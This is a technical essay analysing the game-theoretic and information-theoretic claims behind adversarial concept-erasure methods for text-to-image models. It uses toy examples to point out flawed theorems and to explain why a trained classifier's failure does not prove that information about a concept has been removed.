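Independence and demographic parity have the same mathematical form and the same weaknesses. An employer can satisfy demographic parity by interviewing everyone or nobody, and a model can satisfy independence by always drawing the concept or never drawing it. Both conditions also rule out differences that have a harmless explanation.

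The comparison is much weaker as an argument that erasure is fair. Unequal treatment can harm the people in a protected group, whereas $C$ describes a request. Jane Doe wants her likeness to be absent and doesn't care whether her name and "a woman" produce the same distribution of pictures. A more relevant fairness question is whether the edited model now draws other older women badly, and we can't tell that from independence between $C$ and $X$.

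Fu and colleagues also relate independence to differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record can affect what an algorithm releases. They state that $I(C;X) = 0$ gives the strictest form of this guarantee "with respect to the erased concept". But differential privacy compares the results of training with and without a person's data, while independence compares two types of prompt in one trained model. Jane Doe's photographs could have had a large effect on the weights even if her name in a prompt no longer affects the output.

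### TEA's constrained equilibrium

Farashah and colleagues give a more careful equilibrium theorem for TEA, which applies to the text encoder's output instead of pictures. They include preservation as a constraint. The encoder has to stay in a set $\Theta_\delta$, in which its vectors for neutral prompts differ from the original ones by at most $\delta$ on average. They also make two assumptions:

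- The classifier can be any function of the complete encoder output.
- At least one encoder in $\Theta_\delta$ gives concept prompts and neutral prompts exactly the same distribution of outputs.

Let $q_c$ and $q_n$ be the two distributions of encoder outputs. The encoder tries to minimise $\mathbb{E}_{q_c}[\log D]$, which against the best classifier equals

$$-\log 2 + \mathrm{KL}\!\left(q_c \,\Big\|\, \frac{q_c + q_n}{2}\right).$$

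This reaches its minimum only when $q_c = q_n$. An encoder that achieves this and a classifier that always outputs 0.5 form an equilibrium. The divergence term in TEA's bound on the concept risk is zero at that point, so the concept is as likely to appear for concept prompts as for neutral prompts.

The second assumption matters most, because it amounts to assuming that erasure is possible without much damage. It is also hard to satisfy exactly. Farashah and colleagues note that prompts are discrete, so their encodings are too. For a finite list of prompts, $q_c$ and $q_n$ can match only if concept prompts have exactly the same encodings as neutral prompts. If the encodings are very close but never identical, a perfect classifier still exists. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence for distributions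 with no overlap as $\log 2$, which corresponds to one bit of mutual information. Moving the encodings closer together doesn't reduce the divergence until some of them coincide.

TEA's training set for explicit content makes an exact match even harder. Each of the 50 concept prompts makes up 1/50 of its distribution, but each of the 250 neutral prompts makes up only 1/250. If the neutral prompts are all different, $q_c$ and $q_n$ can match only if the encoder maps neutral prompts to the same encoding in groups of at least five. It would have to merge prompts such as "woman in floral summer dress in garden" and "portrait of a woman picking flowers", which is possible only if $\delta$ is large enough.

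The pictures can be almost independent of the prompt type even when the encodings are not, because the backbone starts from random noise and probably produces similar pictures from similar vectors. The pictures can't contain more information about the prompt type than the encodings do, so matching the encodings exactly would make the pictures independent of it, but an exact match isn't necessary.

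The equilibrium is also fragile. When the classifier outputs 0.5 for everything, every encoder has the same adversarial loss, including the original one. In training, preservation is a penalty instead of a strict limit, so moving the encoder back towards the original can lower the total loss. If the aligned encoder has a preservation loss of 0.02, its total loss with TEA's weights for Stable Diffusion 1.4 is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.02 = 0.367. The original encoder has zero preservation loss, so its total against the same classifier is 0.347. The aligned encoder can therefore be part of an equilibrium in the penalised game only if no other encoder has a lower preservation loss. FADE's total loss has the same problem, because Theorem 5.1 covers the removal loss but not the preservation loss.

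### SCORE's trade-off between erasure and fidelity

TEA's theorem assumes that an encoder can align the two distributions and still meet the preservation constraint. In the SCORE paper, Fu and colleagues instead argue that perfect erasure always has a cost. Their Theorem 4.4 states that, for any erasure method,

$$\mathcal{L}_{fid} + \alpha\, I(C;X) \ge \beta,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{fid}$ is the FID between the edited and original models' pictures for prompts without the concept, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants that depend on the model's capacity. If this is correct, a model with $I(C;X) = 0$ has a fidelity loss of at least $\beta$. TEA's assumption could still hold, but only if $\delta$ allowed that much damage.

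The proof is a sketch. It relies on concept prompts and neutral prompts using some of the same weights, so that changing the weights for one affects the other. This is plausible for fine-tuning, but the theorem can't be true for every erasure method. Suppose the company replaces "Jane Doe" with "a woman" before the prompt reaches the model. For prompt pairs that differ only in this phrase, $I(C;X)$ is zero, and so is the fidelity loss, because the model hasn't changed. A user could get around this rule with a nickname, but the example still contradicts a positive lower bound.

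In Theorem 4.8, Fu and colleagues claim that the fidelity loss increases with a concept's "entanglement", and they use this to explain why "dog" is harder to erase than a niche style. They define entanglement as the mutual information between $C$ and the pictures from prompts that don't mention the concept. But $C$ is 0 for all those prompts, so the definition gives zero for every concept. The intuition may well still be right. The experiments give better evidence for a trade-off, since the TEA setting with the lowest attack success rate also had the worst FID.

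### Erasing several concepts

Fu and colleagues also claim that erasing concepts individually is enough to erase them in combination. According to Theorem 4.6, if $I(C;X) = 0$, then $I(C;X \mid C') = 0$ for any independent concept $C'$. This would mean that a model with "dog" erased can't produce a dog when prompted for "dog in Van Gogh style" either. According to Theorem 4.18, if $I(C_i;X) = 0$ for each of several concepts, then $X$ carries no information about them jointly.

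Two coin flips are enough to disprove both theorems. Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be independent fair flips, and let $X$ be their exclusive-or, which equals 1 if exactly one of them is 1:

| $C_1$ | $C_2$ | $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

$X$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of $C_1$, so $I(C_1;X) = 0$, and the same is true of $C_2$. But the two flips together determine $X$, so $I(C_1, C_2; X) = 1$ bit, which contradicts Theorem 4.18. Once $C_2$ is known, $C_1$ determines $X$, so $I(C_1;X \mid C_2)$ is also 1 bit, which contradicts Theorem 4.6. The swapped gardens and beaches have the same structure, with the scene in place of the second flip.

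The proof of Theorem 4.6 assumes that $P(X \mid C, C') = P(X \mid C')$, which is what it needs to prove. Fu and colleagues add afterwards that the concepts must be "disentangled", but neither the theorem nor the proof includes this condition. The proof of Theorem 4.18 relies on the claim that mutual information is sub-additive, meaning that the joint information is at most the sum of the individual terms. For independent concepts, the inequality goes the other way. The chain rule gives

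$$I(C_1, C_2; X) = I(C_1;X) + I(C_2;X \mid C_1),$$

and when $C_1$ and $C_2$ are independent, the last term is at least as large as $I(C_2;X)$.

How much this matters in practice depends on the neutral rate. If neutral prompts never produce Jane Doe, independence means that prompts with her name never do either, since an average of zero allows no exceptions among the prompts it covers. A neutral rate of 3% allows some. If one in twenty of the prompts that name her asks for a watercolour, the model could draw her in 60% of those watercolours and in none of the other pictures from prompts with her name, and the average would still be 3%. The average sets no limit for combinations that the training prompts don't include.

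The classifiers in these methods assess concepts separately rather than in such combinations. To erase several concepts together, Fu and colleagues give FADE's classifier one output per concept, and Farashah and colleagues train a separate classifier for each celebrity. In the coin example, the best output for each flip would always be 0.5, so neither design would detect the dependence. A classifier with one output per combination could detect it, but would need 1,024 outputs for ten concepts.

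## Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Training may not reach an equilibrium even if one exists. FADE, SCORE, DoCo and TEA all take small gradient steps on network weights, and the theory behind them gives little indication of where those steps lead. Even in a game with only two parameters, training can circle the equilibrium indefinitely. This may matter less in practice, because all four methods stop after a limited number of updates, and a model can stop generating the concept well before training converges.

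### What SCORE's convergence theorem assumes

Fu and colleagues claim in Theorem 3.4 of the SCORE paper that gradient descent converges to an equilibrium with $I(C;X) \to 0$ if the classifier reaches its optimum at every step. In their proof sketch, they note that the game amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, then appeal to standard convergence results for generative adversarial networks (GANs).

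The result they need is presumably Proposition 2 of that paper. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generated distribution converges to the real one under these assumptions:

- Both networks have enough capacity.
- The classifier reaches its optimum after every change to the generator.
- Each update makes a small improvement to the generated distribution itself, not to the weights of a network.

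The proof depends on the last assumption. For a fixed classifier, the value of the game is linear in the generated distribution, and the maximum of a set of linear functions is convex. Small downhill steps on a convex function lead to its global minimum. But the distribution is a highly nonlinear function of the network's weights, so the loss is generally not convex in the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge this, and justify using neural networks by their good performance in practice.

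Erasure also changes the neutral pictures, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is jointly convex in the two distributions, so the idealised argument would still lead to one of the states with $I(C;X) = 0$.

The theorem requires the classifier to reach its optimum at each iteration, but SCORE's algorithm updates it only once per iteration. Goodfellow and colleagues did the same in their experiments, because training the classifier to completion each time would take too much computation. They argue that the classifier stays near its optimum if the generator changes slowly enough. SCORE also freezes 95% of the weights and adds a preservation loss, and the theorem covers neither. We therefore can't infer from the theorem that SCORE converges.

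### A game with one feature

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, analysed a game in which each side has a single parameter. To apply it to erasure, suppose that pictures differ only in how grey the woman's hair is. Let $\theta$ be how much greyer the hair is in pictures from prompts that name Jane Doe than in neutral pictures. At $\theta = 1$ the hair looks like hers, at $\theta = 0$ it matches the neutral pictures, and at negative values it is darker.

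The classifier has one weight, $\psi$, and outputs $D(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-\psi x})$ for a picture with greyness $x$. Neutral pictures have $x = 0$, so it always outputs 0.5 for them. It tries to increase $\log D(\theta)$, and the generator tries to decrease it. If both update at the same time with learning rate $h$, the rules are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - h\,g\,\psi, \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi + h\,g\,\theta, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta\psi}}.$$

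The only equilibrium is $\theta = \psi = 0$. The table shows the game starting from $\theta = 1$ and $\psi = 0$ with $h = 1$. The last two columns show the game with a penalty on the classifier, which is explained below.

| Updates | $\theta$ | $\psi$ | $\theta$ with penalty | $\psi$ with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
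| 3 | 0.52 | 1.14 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 5 | −0.50 | 1.38 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 6 | −1.42 | 1.05 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Without the penalty, the classifier learns that grey hair indicates Jane Doe, and the generator makes the hair darker. After four updates the hair almost matches the neutral pictures. But the classifier's weight is now large, so the next update makes the hair darker than in the neutral pictures. The classifier starts to reverse the association between grey hair and Jane Doe only after this overshoot.

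The distance from the equilibrium, $\sqrt{\theta^2 + \psi^2}$, grows at every update, from 1 to 1.77 by the sixth. A smaller learning rate slows this growth but doesn't stop it, because each update multiplies the squared distance by $1 + h^2g^2$. With $h = 0.1$, a full circuit near the equilibrium takes about 126 updates and increases the distance by about 17%.

If the generator and classifier take turns updating, the outward drift stops at moderate learning rates, but Mescheder and colleagues found that the game then settles into stable cycles. Giving the classifier more updates or a higher learning rate did not make the game converge. The classifier has no optimum unless $\theta$ is exactly zero, because a larger weight always separates the two kinds of picture better. The game therefore cannot meet Theorem 3.4's condition.

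### Penalising the classifier's slope

The game keeps circling because nothing pushes the classifier's weight back to zero once the pictures match. A gradient penalty does this by subtracting $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ from the classifier's objective, which changes its update to

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + h\,(g\,\theta - \gamma\,\psi).$$

With $\gamma = 1$, as in the table, $\theta$ falls steadily and reaches 0.04 after ten updates. For a full-sized classifier, the penalty is the average squared gradient of its raw score with respect to the input picture. Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with this penalty converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and the generator can match the target exactly. They also trained image generators on 1,000 object classes and on high-resolution faces. Training was stable with the penalty, but without it the generators soon produced very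 little variety.

Their proof assumes a fixed target distribution, so it doesn't directly cover erasure, but the underlying problem probably carries over. It arises when the data occupy only a thin slice of the space of possible inputs, as natural images seem to, because the classifier can then keep steep slopes in directions the data never constrain. TEA's encodings of a finite list of prompts are an extreme case of this.

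Adding random noise to the classifier's input also makes the one-parameter game converge. DoCo may get some of this benefit incidentally, since its classifier receives latents that still contain most of their noise. The published classifier losses for FADE, SCORE, DoCo and TEA include no gradient penalty. Adding one would be easy because the classifier is tiny compared with the image model.

### Games without an equilibrium

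The one-parameter game at least has an equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, proved that some games have none when the generator can't match its target. In their example, the data are normally distributed with a standard deviation above 1, while the generator can give its output any mean but can't give it a standard deviation above 1.

Suppose the generator's output is centred correctly. The real data spread further than this output, so the best classifier treats points far from the centre as real. The generator can then improve its objective by moving its entire output far to one side. The classifier adapts, and the generator can again improve its objective by moving.

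Something similar could happen in erasure. If only 5% of the weights can change, pictures from prompts that name Jane Doe may vary less than pictures from neutral prompts. The classifier would learn to associate unusual hair colours with neutral prompts, and the model could respond by giving every woman in the Jane Doe pictures an unusual hair colour. This is only an analogy, because the neutral pictures also change. A mismatch also doesn't always prevent an equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar found that one exists for some GAN losses if the generator's output varies too much rather than too little.

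They also tested whether working GANs are at an equilibrium. They trained three standard types on handwritten digits and on faces for 200,000 generator updates, then froze the classifier and trained the generator for another 10,000. If the GANs had been at an equilibrium, the generator couldn't have lowered its loss. In all six cases the loss fell quickly and the pictures became much worse. Good pictures therefore don't show that a game has reached equilibrium, and an erasure method could pass every test for residual concepts without having reached one.

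A less demanding solution would be enough for Jane Doe's purposes. The company releases its model first, and anyone can then train a new classifier on the pictures. The company therefore wants a model that makes even the best new classifier do as badly as possible, even if the classifier used in training is still changing. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) notes that one exists under mild continuity conditions. Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a compromise, the proximal equilibrium, in which the classifier may improve within a limited neighbourhood before the generator's loss is computed.

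### Three losses for the generator

The one-parameter game used the minimax loss, in which the generator minimises the quantity that the classifier maximises. FADE and TEA instead use the non-saturating loss. A third option is the confusion loss, which is lowest when the classifier outputs 0.5. Tzeng and colleagues proposed it in 2015 for domain adaptation. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes down the classifier's raw score for a concept picture.

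| Loss | Formula | Push at $D = 0.99$ | Push at $D = 0.5$ | Push at $D = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | $\log D$ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Non-saturating | $-\log(1 - D)$ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Confusion | $-\tfrac12\log D - \tfrac12\log(1 - D)$ | 0.49 | 0 | −0.40 |

Erasure starts with pictures that clearly show the concept, so a competent classifier will output values near 1. The minimax loss then gives the generator almost no gradient, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues recommended the non-saturating loss. The non-saturating loss also makes the one-parameter game converge when the steps are infinitely small, but Mescheder and colleagues say this convergence is extremely slow. At a distance of 0.1 from the equilibrium, I calculate that it shrinks the distance by less than 1% per circuit, far too little to offset the 17% growth from simultaneous updates with $h = 0.1$.

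The confusion loss behaves differently because its gradient is zero when the classifier outputs 0.5 and reverses sign below that. From the same starting point as before, with $h = 1$ and no penalty, six simultaneous updates take $\theta$ from 1 to −1.42 with the minimax loss, −1.18 with the non-saturating loss and 0.11 with the confusion loss. In this small game, the confusion loss removes the feature without overshooting. However, an untrained classifier outputs 0.5 for everything and so gives the generator no gradient, which means the classifier needs some training before the generator's updates begin.

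### How SCORE's loss rewards a swap

SCORE applies the non-saturating loss to both kinds of prompt, with the labels reversed.

Suppose that greyness starts at 1 for prompts that name Jane Doe and 0 for neutral prompts, and that the classifier outputs 0.5 at a greyness of 0.5, with a weight of 2. It then outputs 0.73 for the first kind of picture and 0.27 for the second. If the generator makes three updates with a learning rate of 0.2 before the classifier reacts, the values change as follows:

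| Generator updates | Greyness, Jane Doe prompts | Greyness, neutral prompts | SCORE's adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.63 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

After three updates, the neutral pictures have more of Jane Doe's feature than the pictures generated from prompts that name her. The loss is below 1.39, its value when the classifier outputs 0.5 for everything, so this swap lowers the loss until the classifier adapts. Even if training stopped exactly when the two groups had equal amounts of the feature, each would still have half of it.

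The swap doesn't help against the best possible classifier, because that classifier would reverse its labels. Each half of SCORE's loss is then at least $\log 2$, and the total reaches its minimum of 1.39 only when the two distributions match. The ideal equilibrium is therefore the same as before, but training can put the concept into neutral pictures on the way to it. SCORE's preservation loss works against this, but its weight is small.

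### Moving targets, warm-up and early stopping

A fixed target would rule out the swap, but it caused a different problem for TEA. When Farashah and colleagues took the neutral vectors from the frozen original encoder, the classifier's accuracy stayed high throughout training and the encoder's adversarial loss grew. They conclude that the classifier had become too strong to provide useful gradients. Training was stable when they passed the neutral prompts through the current encoder instead.

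One likely reason is that fine-tuning slightly changes every vector the encoder produces. If only the concept vectors come from the edited encoder, the classifier can detect the editing instead of the concept. Using one encoder for both kinds of prompt removes this clue, but then only the preservation loss keeps the neutral vectors near their original values.

DoCo, from Wu and colleagues, and FADE both train the classifier alone first. This warm-up gives the generator a useful direction at the start, but it doesn't help the one-parameter game settle, and it makes the later swings larger. Ten updates to the classifier alone, with $\theta = 1$ and $h = 1$, raise its weight to 2.26. If both sides then take very small steps with the minimax loss, they move around a circle of radius 2.5, compared with 1 without warm-up.

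Early stopping can give the desired result even when training circles the equilibrium instead of converging. Each circuit passes through $\theta = 0$ twice, and the developer can save the model at either point. In the first table, the classifier outputs 0.54 for the concept picture after four updates, so FADE's rule of stopping near 0.5 might end training there. But the output is also 0.5 whenever the classifier's weight passes through zero, which happens on the circle when $\theta$ is furthest from its target. The developer should therefore check the pictures with a separate detector before accepting a stopping point.

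## What a classifier's failure proves about remaining information

FADE stops training when its classifier outputs about 0.5 for every picture. If even the best possible classifier does no better than chance, the pictures carry no information about the type of prompt. But a trained classifier may fall short of the best possible one, so its failure shows only that this particular network didn't detect any such information.

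### What 55% accuracy implies

In the FADE paper, Fu and colleagues consider a trained classifier that can't exceed 55% accuracy. They conclude that the total variation distance between the two sets of pictures is at most 0.1, so the concept can appear at most 10 percentage points more often for concept prompts than for neutral ones. This would be correct for the best possible classifier, whose accuracy is $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$. A trained classifier with accuracy $a$ can only match that or do worse, so

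$$a \le \frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}}{2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \mathrm{TV} \ge 2a - 1.$$

An accuracy of 55% therefore implies a total variation distance of at least 0.1, though the distance could be as high as 1. Suppose FADE's small network has learned to detect grey hair and classifies 55% of the pictures correctly, while a face-recognition system classifies 90% of the same pictures correctly. The distance is then at least 0.8.

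Fu and colleagues monitor the classifier's accuracy to decide when to stop, but they also treat outputs of about 0.5 as a sign of random guessing. A classifier can have outputs near 0.5 and still be accurate. If it outputs 0.51 for every concept picture and 0.49 for every neutral one, a cut-off at 0.5 separates the two kinds perfectly.

### From error to information

Let $e$ be the error of the best possible classifier when the two types of prompt are equally common. The mutual information then lies between two limits:

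$$\log 2 - H(e) \;\le\; I(C;X) \;\le\; (1 - 2e)\log 2.$$

Here $H(e)$ is the uncertainty about whether an event with probability $e$ occurs, computed with natural logarithms. The lower limit follows from Fano's inequality, and the upper limit is due to Hellman and Raviv.

Both limits have short proofs. For a picture $x$, let $q(x)$ be the probability that the best classifier is wrong. The average of $q(x)$ is $e$, and the average of $H(q(x))$ is the uncertainty that remains about the prompt type. Because $H$ is concave, this uncertainty is at most $H(e)$, which gives the lower limit on information. Between 0 and ½, $H(q)$ is also at least $2q \log 2$, so the uncertainty is at least $2e \log 2$, which gives the upper limit.

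At $e = 0.45$, the limits are 0.007 and 0.1 bits. The information is at the lower limit if every picture gives odds of 55 to 45 in favor of one prompt type. It is at the upper limit if 10% of the pictures identify the prompt type with certainty and the rest reveal nothing about it. Suppose Jane Doe appears in 10% of the pictures from prompts with her name and in none of the neutral ones, and the pictures don't otherwise differ. The information is then 0.052 bits. So even when the best possible accuracy is 55%, the model may still draw her in one in ten pictures from prompts with her name.

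Only the lower limit still holds for a trained classifier. Its error $\hat e$ is at least $e$, so $\log 2 - H(\hat e)$ is a valid lower limit if $\hat e$ is below one half. An error of 45% means that the pictures contain between 0.007 bits and 1 bit (the maximum) of information about the concept.

### SCORE's leakage theorems

In the SCORE paper, Fu and colleagues try to derive an upper limit on the remaining information from the best classifier's error. Their Theorem 4.2 states that

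$$I(C;X) \le \log\frac{1}{1 - 2e}.$$

The proof starts correctly from Fano's inequality, which caps the uncertainty left after seeing the picture at $H(e)$. Subtracting this uncertainty from $\log 2$ gives the information and reverses the inequality, so the information is at least $\log 2 - H(e)$, but Fu and colleagues write "at most". The last step also drops a $\log 2$ term. The table compares their formula with the correct limits, in bits.

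| Best possible error | Correct lower limit | Correct upper limit | SCORE's upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.007 | 0.10 | 3.32 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | Infinite |

For errors below about 13%, the formula gives less than the minimum information the pictures must contain, so the theorem is false. With a perfect classifier, it implies that the pictures contain no information about the label. For errors above 25%, it allows more than 1 bit, which is impossible for a yes/no label. Fu and colleagues correctly conclude that leakage vanishes as the lowest possible error approaches 50%. The Hellman–Raviv bound proves this, but their own formula doesn't, because it grows without limit there.

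Two other results in the paper are sounder. Theorem 3.2 bounds the information by $\log 2 - \mathbb{E}[H(D^*(X))]$, where $D^*$ is the best classifier. This bound holds with equality. Lemma 4.15 states that a total variation distance of $\epsilon$ allows at most $\epsilon \log(2/\epsilon)$ of information. The lemma is true, although its proof uses an inequality in the wrong direction. Its bound is also loose, since at $\epsilon = 0.1$ it allows 0.43 bits, when the correct maximum is 0.1 bits.

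Fu and colleagues also try to connect the best classifier to a trained one. According to Theorem 4.10, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the best possible error differs from the trained classifier's error on $n$ sample pictures by at most

$$O\left(\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Standard results of this kind compare a classifier's error on its training sample with its error on new pictures. They don't bound the error of the best possible classifier, which may not belong to the family. For example, a family whose only classifier always outputs "concept prompt" has a VC dimension of zero and an error of 50% on any balanced sample. With enough pictures, the theorem would therefore imply that even the unedited model is free of the concept.

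Theorem 4.16 has the same gap. It states that SCORE needs $O((d + \log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2)$ training samples to reduce the total variation distance to $\epsilon$. A weaker classifier has a smaller $d$, so the theorem implies that erasure against a weaker classifier needs less data. The required number of samples would also be impractical. SCORE uses a ResNet-based CLIP image encoder, which has tens of millions of weights. If $d$ is of that order, $\epsilon = 0.1$ would require billions of images, up to a constant factor, or more than 100,000 in each of SCORE's 8,000 steps.

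Finally, Theorem 4.17 claims that the adversarial loss is an upper bound on the information. A classifier's cross-entropy gives a lower bound instead:

$$I(C;X) \ge \log 2 + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{p_1}[\log D(x)] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\log(1 - D(x))].$$

The lower bound is exact for the best classifier and smaller for any other. In the example with outputs of 0.51 and 0.49, the bound is 0.03 bits, although the pictures contain a full bit of information about the concept. In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018), Moyer, Gao and colleagues derived the adversarial loss from mutual information and pointed out that the loss provides no upper bound on that information. They suggest that adversarial removal may fail because the adversary does not reach the lowest possible cross-entropy and so gives the other network poor gradients.

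### Training a new classifier afterwards

Researchers can test directly whether the adversary missed something by stopping the adversarial training, freezing the edited network and training a new classifier on its output. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, did this with Twitter messages. They trained a network to encode each message as a vector from which a second network could predict something harmless, such as whether the message mentioned another user or had a positive emoji. An adversary tried to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the same vector, and gradient reversal trained the encoder to make that prediction harder. The race labels were estimated automatically from location and wording.

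Every data set had equal numbers of both groups, so guessing would be right half the time. In the experiment on emoji and race, the adversary's accuracy stayed near 50% for most of training and was 49.0% after 50 passes over the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same messages, which reached 56.0%. The table shows the accuracy of new classifiers in all four experiments, in percent.

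| Harmless task | Attribute | Without adversarial removal | After adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed some of the information about race but very little about gender or age. On 166,000 messages not used in the adversarial training, the new classifier for emoji and race did even better, at 59.7%.

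Overfitting doesn't explain the result. If the encoder had learned to hide race only in its training messages, a new classifier would have failed on those messages. Elazar and Goldberg trained new classifiers on 90% of the training messages and tested them on the other 10%, and accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%. They found evidence that rare words were part of the problem, probably because the encoder had received too few updates on them.

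Strengthening the adversary helped only sometimes. For emoji and race, making it larger or giving it more weight did not help. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn its main task. No setting removed the attribute completely in every experiment.

Since the old and new classifiers had the same architecture, the difference in their results must come from how they were trained. The old classifier, the adversary, trained against an encoder that kept changing, while the new one trained on a fixed encoder. Similarly, in the one-feature game, a new classifier would detect the difference in hair colour at the moments when the old one's weight passes through zero.

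Elazar and Goldberg's results concern short texts and small networks from 2018, so the size of the gap may not carry over to image models. But FADE relies on the training classifier in the way these experiments warn against. Farashah and colleagues did train new classifiers to measure TEA's remaining separability, but they used only linear ones.

### Removing information without an opponent

Moyer and colleagues compared an adversarial method with one that has no adversary. They start from an identity for the information that an encoding $z$ of an input $x$ contains about an attribute $c$:

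$$I(z,c) = I(z,x) - I(z,x \mid c).$$

The first term is all the information the encoding gives about the input, and the second is the information it gives to someone who already knows the attribute. To reduce the difference, the method penalises encodings that vary a lot between inputs, and trains a decoder to reconstruct the input from $z$ and $c$ together. Because the decoder already receives the attribute, the encoder gains nothing by including it. The resulting loss is an upper bound on $I(z,c)$, up to a constant, even with a weak decoder, which only makes the bound looser. A weak adversary, by contrast, can miss information about the attribute that remains in the encoding.

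The constant depends only on the data and is usually unknown, so the loss can guide training but the developer can't use it to measure how much information is left. Moyer and colleagues also approximate one of the loss's terms. They tested the method on census records, using an encoding meant to hide gender, and trained new three-layer classifiers to predict gender from it. These were right 77.6% of the time, compared with 88.8% when the encoding came from the adversarial method. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 67.5% of the time, so a good deal of information remained even with the better method. In their experiments too, the adversary trained alongside the encoder did badly, while a new one predicted gender easily.

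A classifier can also mislead by using the wrong features. Suppose a network predicts a person's profession and must not use gender. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a classifier trained to predict gender may rely partly on profession features, even when the gender features alone would give 100% accuracy. This happens if the two are correlated among the examples closest to the classifier's boundary, because using both then widens the margin. Removing whatever the classifier uses can therefore damage the profession features and leave some of the gender features in place. The runways in the airplane example are a similar case.

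An adversary's accuracy at predicting gender can be only 50% even when the network still encodes gender. Suppose, using invented values, that the network compresses each person into one number. It is 1 for one profession and −1 for the other, plus 0.3 for men and minus 0.3 for women. If men and women are equally common in both professions, an adversary that can only distinguish positive from negative numbers gets gender right half the time. But the four possible values, in order, are −1.3 (women), −0.7 (men), 0.7 (women) and 1.3 (men), so a classifier with three cut-offs could identify everyone's gender.

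In experiments on four data sets, one of them synthetic, Kumar and colleagues found that the adversarial method did not remove all the concept's features. On most of the data sets, about as many features remained as after ordinary training.

### LEACE and linear classifiers

For linear classifiers, the problem can be solved exactly, without training against a classifier. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) proves that no linear predictor can get a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if both classes have the same mean vector. This holds for every convex loss, including cross-entropy.

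If the class means are equal, no linear predictor can beat a constant one under a convex loss. A linear predictor's average output for a class is its output at the class mean, and by convexity its average loss over the class is at least the loss at that output. When the means are equal, this output is the same for every class, so a predictor that always gives it does at least as well. Conversely, if a constant guess minimises the cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the predictor's weights must be zero, which is possible only if the means are equal.

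Many transformations make the means equal. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least in mean squared distance. With two classes and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the paper's formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean and $\delta$ is the difference between the class means. Every vector moves parallel to $\delta$, by an amount that takes correlations between features into account.

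Suppose each vector has two features, with $\mu = (0, 0)$ and $\delta = (2, 0)$, so the classes differ on average only in the first feature. Let the features have variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 1. The formula then gives $r(x_1, x_2) = (x_2, x_2)$. It replaces the first feature with its best linear prediction from the second, whose average is the same in both classes. The vector $(3, 1)$ becomes $(1, 1)$. Setting the first feature to zero would give $(0, 1)$, which is a larger change.

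A nonlinear classifier may still find a lot of information about a concept after linear erasure. In the toy example from the discussion of TEA, the two values match for concept prompts and differ for neutral ones. Both class means are $(0.5, 0.5)$, so LEACE changes nothing, but a classifier that checks for a match is always right. A linear score with a cut-off is right 75% of the time, which is possible because LEACE's guarantee covers convex losses, not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a related point about AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks examples. It also tests nonlinear classifiers because they may still recover a linearly erased concept.

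LEACE removes only linear information, which may be enough in practice because there is evidence that neural networks often encode features in linear subspaces. In language models, the LEACE paper applies the method at every layer so that later layers can't easily turn leftover nonlinear information back into linear information. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common way of steering a generative model away from a concept, by changing its internal activations, is a special case of LEACE when the activations have zero mean and their covariance matrix is the identity. But a denoising network is nonlinear, so it may still be able to use the concept after linear erasure.

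Recent work tries to extend erasure to nonlinear classifiers. LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), projects vectors onto a subspace where the whole distributions for the two classes match, not only their means. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) remove the concept gradually and track how much useful information is lost along the way. They report that less is lost with more capable models, whose representations separate different attributes better.

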